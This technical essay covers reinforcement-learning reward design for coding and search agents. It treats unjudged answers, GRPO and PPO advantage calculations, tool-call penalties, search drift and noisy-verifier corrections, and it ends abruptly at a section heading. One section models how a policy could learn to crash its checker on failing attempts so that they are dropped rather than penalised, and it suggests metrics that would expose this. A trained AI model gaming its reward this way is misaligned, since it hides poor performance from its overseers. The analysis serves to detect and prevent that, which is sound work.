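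One overall limit on unjudged answers can miss a fault in a small part of the data. Suppose one type of task supplies 20 of the 512 answers and its test system breaks completely. With the usual five unjudged answers from other tasks, the total is 25, just below the limit, and the policy learns nothing from that type of task. A separate limit for each task type would catch this. Neither limit would have caught the KwaiKAT Team's environment-variable bug, because every affected answer received a verdict. Finding that bug would have required testing the system with known answers.

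## Scoring an answer when its check failed

If an answer still has no verdict after the last retry, the trainer needs a rule for handling it before it can score the rest of the group. The rule affects all eight answers, because they are scored using the same mean and standard deviation.

### Five rules for the same group

Suppose four answers in a group are correct, two are wrong, and two are unjudged because their hosts crashed. The table gives the advantages under five rules, computed with the population standard deviation.

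| Rule for unjudged answers | Correct (4) | Wrong (2) | Unjudged (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Drop them before scoring | +0.71 | −1.41 | no gradient |
| Mask them after scoring | +1.00 | −1.00 | no gradient |
| Fill in the mean of the judged answers | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |
| Score them as −1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

If the trainer drops the two unjudged answers before scoring, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the other six. If it masks them after scoring, it gives them a reward of 0, computes the mean and standard deviation from all eight, and then blocks the gradient from the two unjudged answers.

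For rewards of 0 and 1, Pu and colleagues derive a shortcut that makes such cases easy to check. If k of n answers are correct, then

```
advantage of a correct answer =  √((n − k) / k)
advantage of a wrong answer   = −√(k / (n − k))
```

Dropping leaves n = 6 and k = 4, which gives √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 and −√(4/2) ≈ −1.41. The same formula shows what the advantages would have been if both failed checks had worked:

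| True verdicts on the two unjudged answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| One correct, one wrong | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Both wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Dropping the unjudged answers gives values inside this range. Scoring them as 0 gives the right values only if both were wrong. If both were correct, each gets −1 when it should have received +0.58, so the update makes two correct answers less likely.

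Random false zeros mostly weaken the reward signal, but false zeros that are more common for one kind of answer also bias it. For example, if overloaded hosts fail mainly during long test runs, the policy learns to avoid programs that take long to test.

Masking the unjudged answers after scoring removes their false penalty but still counts them as zeros in the mean, which stays at 0.5 when the judged answers average 0.67. The six remaining advantages then sum to +2 instead of 0. In a group with six correct answers and two unjudged ones, dropping the unjudged answers before scoring leaves six equal rewards and therefore no gradient. Masking them after scoring gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 with no negative advantage to balance it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat what it already does, although the group contains no evidence that anything else is worse.

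Filling in the mean for unjudged answers enlarges the advantages of the judged ones, and the effect grows as fewer answers are judged. The unjudged answers get an advantage of 0 and the mean stays at 0.67, but the two extra rewards at the mean lower the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.41. With N judged answers in a group of G, each judged advantage is multiplied by √(G/N), which here is √(8/6), or about 1.15. If only two of the eight answers had verdicts, one correct and one wrong, their advantages would double from ±1 to ±2.

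The last rule arises by accident. Many programs mark a missing value with a sentinel, a number that can't occur as real data, such as −1. If the trainer treats that number as a reward, a host crash scores lower than a wrong answer. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. In a group with two correct answers, two wrong and four unjudged, the mean reward is −0.25, so the wrong answers get a normalized advantage of +0.30 and the update makes them more likely.

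### Masked GRPO in iCoder-27B

Yang and colleagues, who trained iCoder-27B to write circuit designs and GPU kernels, use a −1 sentinel but keep it out of the calculation. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each answer i in a group, the trainer sets m_i = 1 if the reward is in that range and m_i = 0 otherwise. It then computes

```
N   = Σ m_i
μ   = (1/N) · Σ m_i · r_i
σ²  = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ m_i · (r_i − μ)²
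A_i = m_i · (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)
```

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is dropping before scoring, written so that the unjudged answers can stay in the same array as the others. If a group has no more than one judged answer, all its advantages are 0.

The formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1, so its results differ slightly from those in the table. The four correct answers get +0.65 and the two wrong ones get −1.29. The gap between the sample and population formulas grows as more verdicts are missing. With only one correct and one wrong answer, the population formula gives ±1 and the sample formula gives ±0.71, so a group with very few verdicts has somewhat less influence under the sample formula.

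Yang and colleagues argue against filling in the mean when a check fails, because this inflates the other answers' advantages, and against keeping −1 as an ordinary reward, because this creates a false penalty. They don't report training runs that compare the rules.

In their GPU tasks, scoring a GPU failure as 0 would also rank the affected kernel below one that doesn't compile. A kernel earns 1.0 if it is correct and more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference, 0.5 if it is correct but not that fast, 0.2 if it compiles but gives wrong results, and 0.05 if it doesn't compile. A reward of 0 is for kernels that try to cheat, for instance by copying their input to the output.

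It can also reverse the signal for other answers. Suppose a group of four contains one kernel at each of the top three levels and one unjudged kernel:

| Kernel | Reward | Advantage if the trainer drops the unjudged kernel | Advantage if it scores that kernel as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and faster | 1.0 | +1.07 | +1.32 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
| Compiles, wrong results | 0.2 | −0.91 | −0.52 |
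| Unjudged | – | no gradient | −0.98 |

The kernel that is correct but no faster scores slightly below the average of the judged answers. Including the false zero lowers the average below that kernel's score, so the update reinforces the kernel.

The trainer also has to choose what to divide the total loss by. Yang and colleagues divide by the number of judged answers. If an outage leaves 256 of 512 answers unjudged, dividing by 512 would halve the update. Dividing by 256 keeps it at full size, but the update is noisier than usual because it is based on half as many answers.

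An advantage of 0 removes an answer from the update only if the loss has no other terms. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward the original model and applies to every token regardless of its advantage. Yang and colleagues turn this penalty off. Pu and colleagues use one, and leave dropped episodes out of both parts of the loss and out of the token count they divide the loss by.

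Failed checks can affect task sampling as well as the advantages. iCoder's training system sorts tasks by the policy's success rate and changes how often it samples each difficulty level during training. Suppose the policy solves a task 60% of the time, but 30% of the checks fail. If the system counts unjudged answers as attempts, the measured success rate falls to 42%, and the task moves from the 50–75% level to the 25–50% level. Unjudged answers therefore need to be masked out of the success rate as well as the reward.

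### Why agent trainers drop first

Pu and colleagues remove episodes with server faults before computing the mean and standard deviation of their AppWorld agent's rewards. Rewards are only 0 or 1, so a server crash recorded as 0 looks the same as a failed task. They considered masking these episodes after scoring but decided against it, because the false failures would still affect both statistics.

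Whether unjudged rollouts are excluded before or after scoring matters less in large groups if only a few checks fail. With 32 rollouts, of which 20 succeed, 10 fail and 2 are unjudged, dropping the unjudged rollouts before scoring gives each success +0.71 and each failure −1.41, while masking them after scoring gives +0.77 and −1.29. The distortion depends on the share of rollouts left unjudged, so if a quarter of the 32 checks fail, it is as large as in a group of eight with two failed checks.

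Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, train models to work through complete agent programs such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, each running in a remote sandbox. They, too, drop a rollout before scoring if its sandbox fails explicitly, for example with an HTTP error or a failure to start. The rollout then counts in neither the advantage calculation nor the update. The system stops slow rollouts when they reach a time limit, but Song and colleagues don't say what reward these receive. If that reward is 0, a slow host can still turn a good rollout into a failure.

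How far a fault spreads depends on whether training uses GRPO or PPO. The paper's GRPO runs used 32 tasks with eight rollouts each, and its PPO runs used 256 tasks with one rollout each. In the paper's version of PPO, the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.67 and a crashed rollout gets 0, that rollout has an advantage of −0.67, but the other 255 keep theirs. The critic also learns from the false zero and will predict rewards that are too low for similar tasks. Dropping the crashed rollout avoids both the false advantage and the critic's error.

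A description of a rule can leave unclear whether the trainer drops failed checks before or after it computes the baseline. A trainer might give a container that failed to start a reward of 0 and a loss mask of 0. The mask blocks that rollout's gradient, but the 0 may still enter the baseline. This can also happen in trainers that subtract the mean reward of the other answers in the group and don't divide by the standard deviation. In the group of eight, the judged answers get advantages of +0.57 and −0.57 if the two zeros count, and +0.40 and −0.80 if the trainer drops them first. To test whether such a trainer drops the zeros first, engineers can give it this group and check that the judged advantages sum to 0.

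Dropping has a cost, because a smaller group is less likely to contain both a success and a failure. Pu and colleagues calculate this chance, for n independent rollouts that each succeed with probability p, as

```
1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n
```

On a hard task with a 5% success rate, a group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of being useful, meaning that it contains both correct and incorrect answers. If the trainer has to drop two rollouts, the chance falls to 26%. For a group of 32, dropping eight lowers the chance from 81% to 71%. Scoring the unjudged rollouts as 0 doesn't recover the lost information and can create a false contrast. For example, if seven answers are correct and the check on the eighth fails, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65.

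The trainer could instead generate replacements for dropped answers, but in synchronous training the whole batch would have to wait for another rollout and another check.

### When a zero reward gives a zero advantage

*Code-A1* gives unjudged answers a reward of 0 when the retries run out, instead of dropping them. The paper claims that this prevents a faulty update because the answers in a group share the same reward and so have an advantage of 0.

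The claim is true only when every answer in the group has the same reward, as when all eight checks fail, or when some fail and every judged answer earned 0. In the example with four correct answers, the two unjudged ones get −1, the same as wrong answers.

Complete failure is more likely with Code-A1 than with most systems, because all the answers in a training step share one sandbox request. If that request never returns, every answer in the step gets 0. The claim would then hold, but the policy would learn nothing from that step's rewards.

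Answers are hardest to score when only some of the results arrive. The sandbox script prints each result as soon as it has one. If a program halfway through the list hangs and the trainer uses the output it has already received, the earlier answers get real rewards and the later ones get 0. Code-A1 rewards the share of tests that a program passes. Suppose seven programs in a group each score 0.8 and the eighth gets 0 because it has no result. The eighth program's advantage is then −2.65, and the other seven each get +0.38 even though they all scored the same.

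Code-A1 also trains a second model to write the tests, and a zero from a failed check could do more damage there. For each programming question, the trainer has eight groups of test suites and updates this model only on the group whose rewards vary most. If all eight suites in a group score 0.8, the trainer would normally skip that group because its rewards don't vary. But if one check fails and counts as 0, the standard deviation rises to 0.26, and the trainer may choose the group because of the failure. Dropping suites whose checks failed before comparing the groups would prevent this.

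### Failures that the policy caused

A failure that the policy caused is evidence about the answer, so the trainer should score it. On AppWorld, such an episode gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues instead gave −0.2 to rollouts in their software-repair run that crashed, timed out or left no usable patch. They wanted to distinguish these rollouts from ones that produced a wrong patch, which still got 0.

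If the two unjudged answers in the group of eight had instead been crashes of this kind, the advantages would be +0.99 for the correct answers, −0.81 for the wrong patches and −1.17 for the crashes. The extra penalty has a mild effect here because the successes account for most of the variation in reward. On a hard task with no successes, the penalty determines the whole update. If seven patches fail their tests and score 0, and one rollout crashes and scores −0.2, the advantages are +0.38 for each wrong patch and −2.65 for the crash. A penalty of −0.01 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

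This may help early in training, when an agent first needs to learn to submit something. Without the penalty, such a group would have no gradient. But the update also reinforces seven wrong patches, and it keeps doing so on every task the policy can't solve. The trainer could limit this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Each wrong patch would then get +0.025 and the crash −0.175.

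With this method, a 9-billion-parameter model went from solving 31.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks to 47.9%. The run differed from the AppWorld one in several other ways, and Pu and colleagues report no version without the penalty, so we can't tell from the gain whether −0.2 was better than 0. Each episode was limited to 6 GB of memory and 90 minutes, so a task that needed more of either would produce penalties whatever the policy wrote.

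Some systems give each kind of failure its own penalty. You, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SyncPlan*, train a language model to write plans for several characters in a video game, including instructions to wait for one another. A plan can succeed, contain a syntax error, contain an error of meaning, run out of time, or end in a deadlock, where characters wait for each other forever. The reward is

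```
reward = progress + bonus for success − penalty for the type of failure
```

Syntax errors and deadlocks have the largest penalties because they usually mean the plan is unusable. The progress term gives some credit to a plan that achieves part of the task before it fails, so a plan that runs out of time close to the goal can score better than one that never starts.

A trainer for coding agents can give similar credit when an agent runs out of time. It can test the changes the agent has made so far and give a reduced reward, such as 0.5, if they pass. The agent still has a reason to finish on time, but a working patch no longer scores below a wrong one just because the agent didn't submit it.

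Negative rewards can conflict with a sentinel. iCoder's mask treats any value outside 0 to 1 as a missing verdict, so it would silently drop every −0.2 reward in Pu and colleagues' scheme. Yang and colleagues themselves use −1 in an earlier training stage as a real score for kernels that don't compile. A separate true-or-false field that records whether the check produced a verdict avoids this conflict, even if the reward scale later changes.

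### Malformed tool calls

An agent can also make a small mistake in an otherwise good rollout, such as leaving out a required argument in a tool call. The system can return the error message, let the agent try again, and score only the final result. Or it can subtract a penalty for the bad call, whatever the final result.

Scoring only the result is simpler, and the agent still loses a turn when its mistake makes a call fail. Pu and colleagues favor this kind of reward in general, arguing that rewards for intermediate behavior are imperfect substitutes for success and that the policy can learn to pursue them instead. On AppWorld, their agent scored 77.7% when trained with partial credit for each test passed and 79.5% when only full success counted. That difference is close to the noise in their evaluation, and the experiment didn't involve penalties for tool calls.

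This approach is weak because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent makes five malformed calls and then solves the task, the update makes all five more likely, along with the useful steps. Over many rollouts, the policy can still learn to avoid such calls if they lower its chance of success, but training does little to discourage them if the policy nearly always recovers.

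*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes penalties that apply even when the rollout succeeds. They cover calls with missing or incorrect parameters, calls the model writes inside its private reasoning (where the system can't execute them), repeated calls to the same tool in one turn, and too many parallel calls. The largest part of the reward still depends on passing all the tests.

The KwaiKAT Team uses PPO partly because it can penalize the turn in which a mistake occurred, whereas GRPO would penalize the whole rollout. Suppose all eight rollouts in a GRPO group solve a task, but one gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 1 because of a malformed call. That rollout's advantage is −2.65 on every token, including those of its correct patch. As with the −0.2 penalty, dividing by the standard deviation makes a small deduction count as much as a complete failure.

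Penalties can also teach the policy to use its tools less. If one call in ten is malformed and each malformed call is penalized 0.2, a call loses 0.02 on average. An agent that makes 20 calls to test its work carefully would then lose 0.4 on average, compared with 0.04 for one that guesses after two calls. This incentive weakens as the policy makes fewer mistakes, but early in training it could discourage the testing that leads to correct answers.

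Some malformed tool calls come from errors in the software that reads the model's output. Song and colleagues found that when this software read the output as it arrived, it sometimes cut off a correctly written call too early. A format penalty would have punished the model for the software's error. The researchers now wait until the turn is complete and read the output all at once.

In this system, the OpenClaw program often prompts the model to rewrite a malformed call. The trainer keeps the branch with the longest valid continuation and discards the abandoned attempt, so the malformed call receives no penalty, and no reward if the rollout succeeds. If a rollout splits into too many branches, which usually indicates repeated or failed generation, the trainer discards the whole rollout. Some of those rollouts may have failed because of the policy, and discarding them removes the evidence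 that it did badly.

A tool error justifies dropping a rollout only if it makes the final verdict meaningless. If an agent recovers from a temporary fault and produces a patch that the final check can judge, the result is valid. The KwaiKAT Team even adds command failures, missing software and cut-off output to some of its training environments so that the model learns to continue after an error. Dropping every rollout that contained a tool error would also favor short ones. If 1% of commands fail at random, at least one failure occurs in 18% of rollouts with 20 commands and 63% of those with 100.

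### Can a policy escape a penalty by crashing?

If an answer is dropped when its check crashes, but a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, the policy might learn to crash the checker whenever it is likely to be wrong. Under the AppWorld and iCoder rules, this would work only if the system misclassified a crash caused by the policy as an infrastructure failure.

A small model shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose the policy chooses among three outcomes: success with probability p, a judged failure with probability q, and a crash with probability c = 1 − p − q. It has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome, and the softmax function turns the three logits into probabilities. When the policy chooses an outcome with advantage A, the update changes the logits by

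```
chosen outcome:  A · (1 − its probability)
other outcomes: −A · (their probability)
```

If the trainer drops crashes, the mean reward of the judged answers is p/(p + q). A success therefore has an advantage of q/(p + q), and a judged failure has −p/(p + q). Weighted by how often each occurs, these advantages average zero, so the terms for the outcomes that the policy didn't choose cancel. The expected changes are

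```
success logit:  + p · q / (p + q)
failure logit:  − p · q / (p + q)
crash logit:      0
```

If the trainer instead scores crashes as 0, the mean reward is p, and the expected changes are

```
success logit:  + p · (1 − p)
failure logit:  − p · q
crash logit:    − p · c
```

The results below use the proportions from the group of eight (p = 1/2, q = 1/4, c = 1/4) and omit the division by the standard deviation.

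| Rule for crashes | Success logit | Failure logit | Crash logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop before scoring | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0 |
| Mask after scoring | +0.188 | −0.156 | −0.031 |
| Score as 0 | +0.250 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Dropping neither rewards nor discourages crashing. Masking after scoring slightly discourages it as a side effect, because the advantages don't sum to zero.

The probability of a crash can change even when its logit doesn't, because the probabilities of success, failure and crashing must add up to 1. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time, fails 60% and crashes 30%. As dropping crashes lowers the failure logit and raises the success logit by the same amount, some of the probability that failure loses goes to crashes. Their share rises to 38%, when success and failure are both at 31%, and then falls, returning to 30% when the success rate reaches 60%. If crashes are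 scored as 0 instead, their share still rises early on, but at the start it rises only about a seventh as fast.

Real agents also have an option that this model leaves out. They can see how the work is going before they decide what to do next. Suppose an agent finds that its patch fails a test, and its chance of success from that point is s. The mean reward of the judged answers in the group is b, and the agent crashes the sandbox at this point with probability c. The expected change in the crash logit at that point is

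```
drop crashes:        c · (1 − c) · (b − s)
score crashes as 0: −c · (1 − c) · s
```

With b = 0.5, s = 0.1 and c = 0.1, dropping changes the crash logit by +0.036, and scoring as 0 changes it by −0.009. Under dropping, continuing has a negative expected advantage because the agent will probably do worse than the group, while crashing has zero advantage, so training makes crashing more likely. The objection is therefore correct whenever the agent can tell that its prospects are below average and can cause a crash that the system classifies as an infrastructure failure.

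The training curve could hide the problem. Suppose half of all rollouts reach a point where their chance of success is 90%, and the other half reach a point where it is 10%. Without crashes, 50% of all rollouts succeed. If the policy learns to crash whenever its chance is 10%, the success rate among judged rollouts rises to 90%, but only 45% of all rollouts succeed. Engineers should therefore plot successes as a share of all rollouts, successes as a share of judged rollouts, and the number of dropped rollouts per step.

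How often this happens hasn't been measured directly, because Pu and colleagues have no count of excluded episodes and haven't tried scoring them all as failures. They recorded no responses aborted by the generation software during the 90 steps of their main run, but that count doesn't include AppWorld server crashes.

For final checks, a limited retry can remove most of the incentive to crash the check. If a check crashes, the system repeats it in a fresh sandbox on another host and counts a second crash as a failure. If host faults are independent and affect 1% of checks, both attempts would fail by chance for one answer in 10,000, or about one every 20 steps in the running example. A program that reliably crashes its sandbox would get 0 every time. The trainer would have to suspend this rule during an outage, when many checks fail at once. Retrying also doesn't work for crashes during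 the agent's rollout, because a second attempt would produce a different rollout.

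## Changing search results, unstable tests and inconsistent rewards

A check can run without errors and still score the same answer differently at different times. Suppose an answer names a country's finance minister. In March, the search returns pages that confirm the name, so the answer earns a reward of 1. In April, after a reshuffle, the search returns pages about the successor, and the same answer earns 0.

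Rewards are consistent if the same answer to the same prompt gets the same reward whenever the trainer checks it. A consistent reward can still be wrong, for example when a checker rejects the same true claim every day. If the same answer gets different rewards, at least one of them is wrong unless the facts have changed between checks.

### Why search results change

Search drift is the change over time in what a search engine returns for the same query. It happens when publishers add, edit or delete pages, and when search engines change their rankings. Ranking changes matter most to a checker that reads only the first few results. The visual search benchmark *VistaHop* (2026) uses the top three, so a page that falls from third place to fourth is no longer part of the evidence.

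Location can also affect rewards if reward workers in different regions receive different search results. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran English queries from the United States and Germany and found only minor differences. Fixing the location in every request is still an easy precaution.

The largest changes come from providers. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2025. In the retirement notice, it told customers that existing instances would stop working and recommended Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies current web data to a language model as it writes a response. A claim checker built to read Bing's ranked results therefore needed a new provider or a new design. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for websites that use its embedded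 search box to search the entire web to move to another product. Changing providers partway through a training run also changes the reward function.

### How much results change over weeks

Kirsten and colleagues ran the same queries twice, two months apart, and found that 45% of the pages in Google's ordinary results appeared both times. For AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above those results, the overlap was 18%. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports that Google's result lists become steadily less similar as the time between searches grows. Results were much more stable for some queries than for others.

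Search results can change even for queries about the past. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) describes repeated searches for videos from fixed historical periods. After three months, the overlap with the first collection had fallen to about 0.3 for some topics. Deleted videos alone can't explain this, because the later searches also returned old videos that the earlier ones had missed.

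That overlap is a Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either:

```
J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

Jaccard similarity, the share of all distinct entries that appear in both lists, can make changes look larger than they are. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.35 between the sources that AI search engines cite on consecutive days, and concludes that roughly 65% of sources change overnight. But two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.35 share about half their entries.

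Some of this instability is random and would show up in two searches made minutes apart. Kirsten and colleagues asked generative search engines questions that could be answered yes, no or neither. Up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes and up to 28% within 24 hours, which suggests that waiting a day added very little instability.

In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) separate random variation from change over time more clearly. They collected daily answers to 651 questions about American home internet for 90 days and counted how often each page was cited. Within a two-week window, 63 to 67% of the variation between pages of the same website was repeatable. Windows two weeks apart shared 40% of this variation for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%.

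None of these studies measures how often a claim's verdict changes, and the reward depends on that verdict. Nine of ten search results can change without affecting the reward if the tenth still confirms the claim, but sometimes a single new page reverses the verdict. Some evidence also suggests that drift is mild over the length of a training run. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (2024) compares retrieval systems on dated versions of the same document collections. The systems' effectiveness changed little in a collection covering several months and much more in one that simulates decades.

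### Eight identical answers

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt make the same claim, and the reward is 1 if the search results support it. The checker uses an old result for four answers and, for the other four, a new one that reverses the verdict. Because the group is evenly split, four answers get an advantage of +1 and four get −1. These advantages are noise, because the answers don't differ in anything the reward is supposed to measure.

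If the eight answers are identical token for token, their contributions to the update cancel and the policy doesn't change. Usually, though, the answers make the same claim in different words, and the update favors whatever wording the first four happened to use. This bias can be systematic when a trainer scores each answer as soon as it is complete. Short answers tend to reach the checker first, so if the verdict changed from true to false partway through, the update would favor short answers.

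If the verdict on one claim changes from supported to unsupported, the precision of a 40-claim answer falls by only 1/41. But if this happens to four of eight otherwise identical answers, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of −1 and the other four +1. Subtracting only the mean, as Chen and colleagues do, gives about −0.012 and +0.012.

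If the checker uses one snapshot (a fixed, dated copy of the search results) for the whole group, all eight answers get the same reward, so every advantage is 0 whether or not the snapshot supports the claim.

Without a snapshot, the verdict on a decisive claim can change between the checks for a group. If the verdict changes once every 100 days on average and the checks all run within six minutes, the chance of this is about 1 in 24,000. A 200-step run with 64 groups per step has 12,800 groups, so the expected number of affected groups is about 0.5. But if half the workers read day-old results from a cache while the others search live, the chance rises to 1 in 100, or about 128 groups. Uneven caching can therefore cause more inconsistency within groups than changes in search results during the checks.

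### What a shared snapshot doesn't fix

A snapshot of search results covers only the queries it contains. If two answers make the same claim but the checker words its queries differently, the searches can still return different evidence.

The snapshot may also be wrong. Suppose four answers name the new finance minister and four name the old one, but the snapshot predates the reshuffle. The outdated answers get +1 and the correct ones get −1.

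When the prompt returns in the next epoch, a new search snapshot reverses which answers are marked correct. If the policy has learned to give the outdated name six times out of eight, the two correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 each and the six outdated ones get −0.58. This corrects the policy, but the earlier training on this prompt had pushed it toward the wrong answer. If the facts never changed and a page only dropped in the rankings, the policy moves back and forth for no reason.

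A snapshot for each prompt also can't protect a baseline that uses rewards from other prompts, such as the batch mean that Hu and colleagues use in FlashREINFORCE. Suppose switching providers halfway through scoring a batch lowers the checker's acceptance rate from 50% to 30% for equally good answers. The batch mean is 0.4, so the average advantage is +0.1 in the first half and −0.1 in the second. If the shift is unrelated to what the policy wrote, it won't favor any particular kind of answer over many batches, but it makes every update noisier.

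A critic causes a similar problem because it learns its baseline from past rewards. If it predicts 0.5 for prompts whose average reward has just fallen to 0.3, answers to those prompts get an average advantage of −0.2 until the critic learns the new average.

Validation curves can mislead for the same reason. If 60% of answers pass on Monday and 55% on Friday, the policy may have become worse, or the search results may have changed. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone, because the two checkpoints were tested under different conditions.

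### Random errors with steady rates

Random errors are easier to handle than drift if they occur at a constant rate. Let r be an answer's true reward, either 0 or 1. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability b (the false-negative rate). The average observed reward is then

```
E[observed reward] = a + (1 − a − b) · r
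```

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. If a + b = 1, both earn the same on average and the reward contains no information about correctness, and if a + b is greater than 1, wrong answers earn more.

By this formula, even a serious fault can leave most of the signal intact. The environment-variable bug in the KwaiKAT Team's system produced wrong verdicts for 6 to 7% of samples. If those errors had been random and equally common in both directions, the gap would still have been about 0.87.

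The formula describes only the average, though. Any one group of eight may contain several errors, and training can fail even when a + b is below 1.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this formula to derive two corrections. The backward correction solves it for r:

```
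corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)
```

With the same error rates, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their corrected reward averages 1. The average for wrong answers is 0.

The forward correction requires only b, the rate at which correct answers are rejected. It weights the update by +b for an accepted answer and by b − 1 for a rejected one. In this example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, and they average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The policy improves because lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of the others.

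To estimate b, the share of correct answers that the main checker rejects, during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a second checker, a small language model. Suppose the main checker accepts 200 of 512 answers and the second checker reviews 10% of the rejections. If it overturns five, there are probably about 50 false negatives in all, so b is about 50 / (50 + 200) = 0.2. This assumes that all 200 accepted answers are correct. For checking claims, the second checker would need better evidence, perhaps from another search provider, because it would probably repeat the mistake if it read the same outdated pages.

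Standard GRPO cancels both corrections. If four of eight answers pass, the backward correction gives rewards of 1.29 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average reward of the other answers in the group and use a fixed scale. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly.

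That change removes some of the protection in the identical-answers example. If one snapshot makes the checker reject all eight answers, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0, but the forward correction gives each −0.8.

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker often rejects correct answers because of their format. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. In the middle column, successful appeals change the reward but there is no further correction.

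| Model | Rules only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone, but it's unclear how much of this came from knowing the error rate. The forward correction is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of 1 − b from every reward, and the backward correction multiplies ordinary mean-centered advantages by a constant. The main comparisons don't include an uncorrected run with the same baseline and scaling, so some of the gain may come from dropping GRPO's normalization.

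### Error rates that vary by topic or date

Both corrections assume that a and b are the same for every answer, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Search drift breaks both assumptions, because outdated results mainly affect answers about recent events and a provider change can alter a and b overnight.

Suppose b is 0.6 for claims about recent events and 0.1 for settled facts, and a is 0.1 for both. If a fifth of the true claims are recent, the average b is 0.2. The backward correction with that average gives

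```
true recent claim:    (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 0.43
true settled claim:   (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 1.14
```

Both should be 1. A policy that chooses its own claims would learn to avoid recent events, even when its claims about them are correct. An outdated snapshot can be worse. If it names the old minister and not the new one, the checker accepts the wrong name and rejects the correct one every time, so a and b are both 1 for that question, and no correction based on the average rates would restore the right sign.

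Cai and colleagues derive the remaining error. If w is the weight that the verdict gives an answer and G is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, then for answers with the same true reward r

```
E[w · G | r] = E[w | r] · E[G | r] + Cov(w, G | r)
```

The corrections address the first term. The covariance is zero if errors are unrelated to the policy's output, but not if the checker is stricter on some topics or styles than others.

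The estimate of b also lags when rates change over time, because it is a moving average. If each step's new estimate has a weight of 10%, the average takes about seven steps to move halfway to the new value after a sudden change.

An imperfect correction can still help. In one test, Cai and colleagues set the false-positive rate to 0.2 and varied the false-negative rate from 0.05 to 0.45 depending on the answer's format. The uncorrected run averaged 17.6%, below the model's 20.3% before training, although the two error rates never summed to more than 0.65. The backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%. A formula based on the answer's text decided each error, so identical answers always got the same verdict. The result therefore applies to rewards that are consistent but sometimes wrong, and doesn't show that the corrections can handle drift.

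### Unstable tests

Software tests can also give different results for the same code, for example when they depend on timing, a remote website or the version of a library. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and selects among its versions by test scores. They reran each of 1,929 evaluations from SWE-bench Verified three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core.

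| Comparison | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Between three runs with four cores | 2 (0.10%) |
| Between the archived verdict and the reruns | 23 (1.19%) |
| Between the original images and rebuilt ones | 16 (0.83%) |

Changes since the original evaluation were more than ten times as common as disagreements between immediate reruns. Reducing the processor allowance changed the majority verdict in only two evaluations, both of which had also varied with four cores.

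The 23 changes came from four tasks. Seven followed a revision to the list of required tests. Nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which was impossible in the reruns because Ding and colleagues had disconnected the containers from the network. The other seven, all on one task, remain unexplained and didn't recur on a second host.

At these rates, random disagreement would affect about one answer every two steps in the running example, and changes since an earlier evaluation would affect about six answers per step. The real figures for a training run could be quite different, because the evaluations cover only three repositories and program-generated training tasks may have less reliable tests. In Amazon's sandbox study, the verdicts on 3% of reference patches depended on execution conditions.

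An unstable test does the most harm when it makes some patches in a group fail and lets others pass. If a required website disappears, all eight patches in a group fail and the trainer only loses a useful prompt. But if the policy writes eight correct patches and the test fails each one at random 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one fails. If exactly one fails, that correct patch gets a normalized advantage of −2.65.

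### Frozen corpora and dated snapshots

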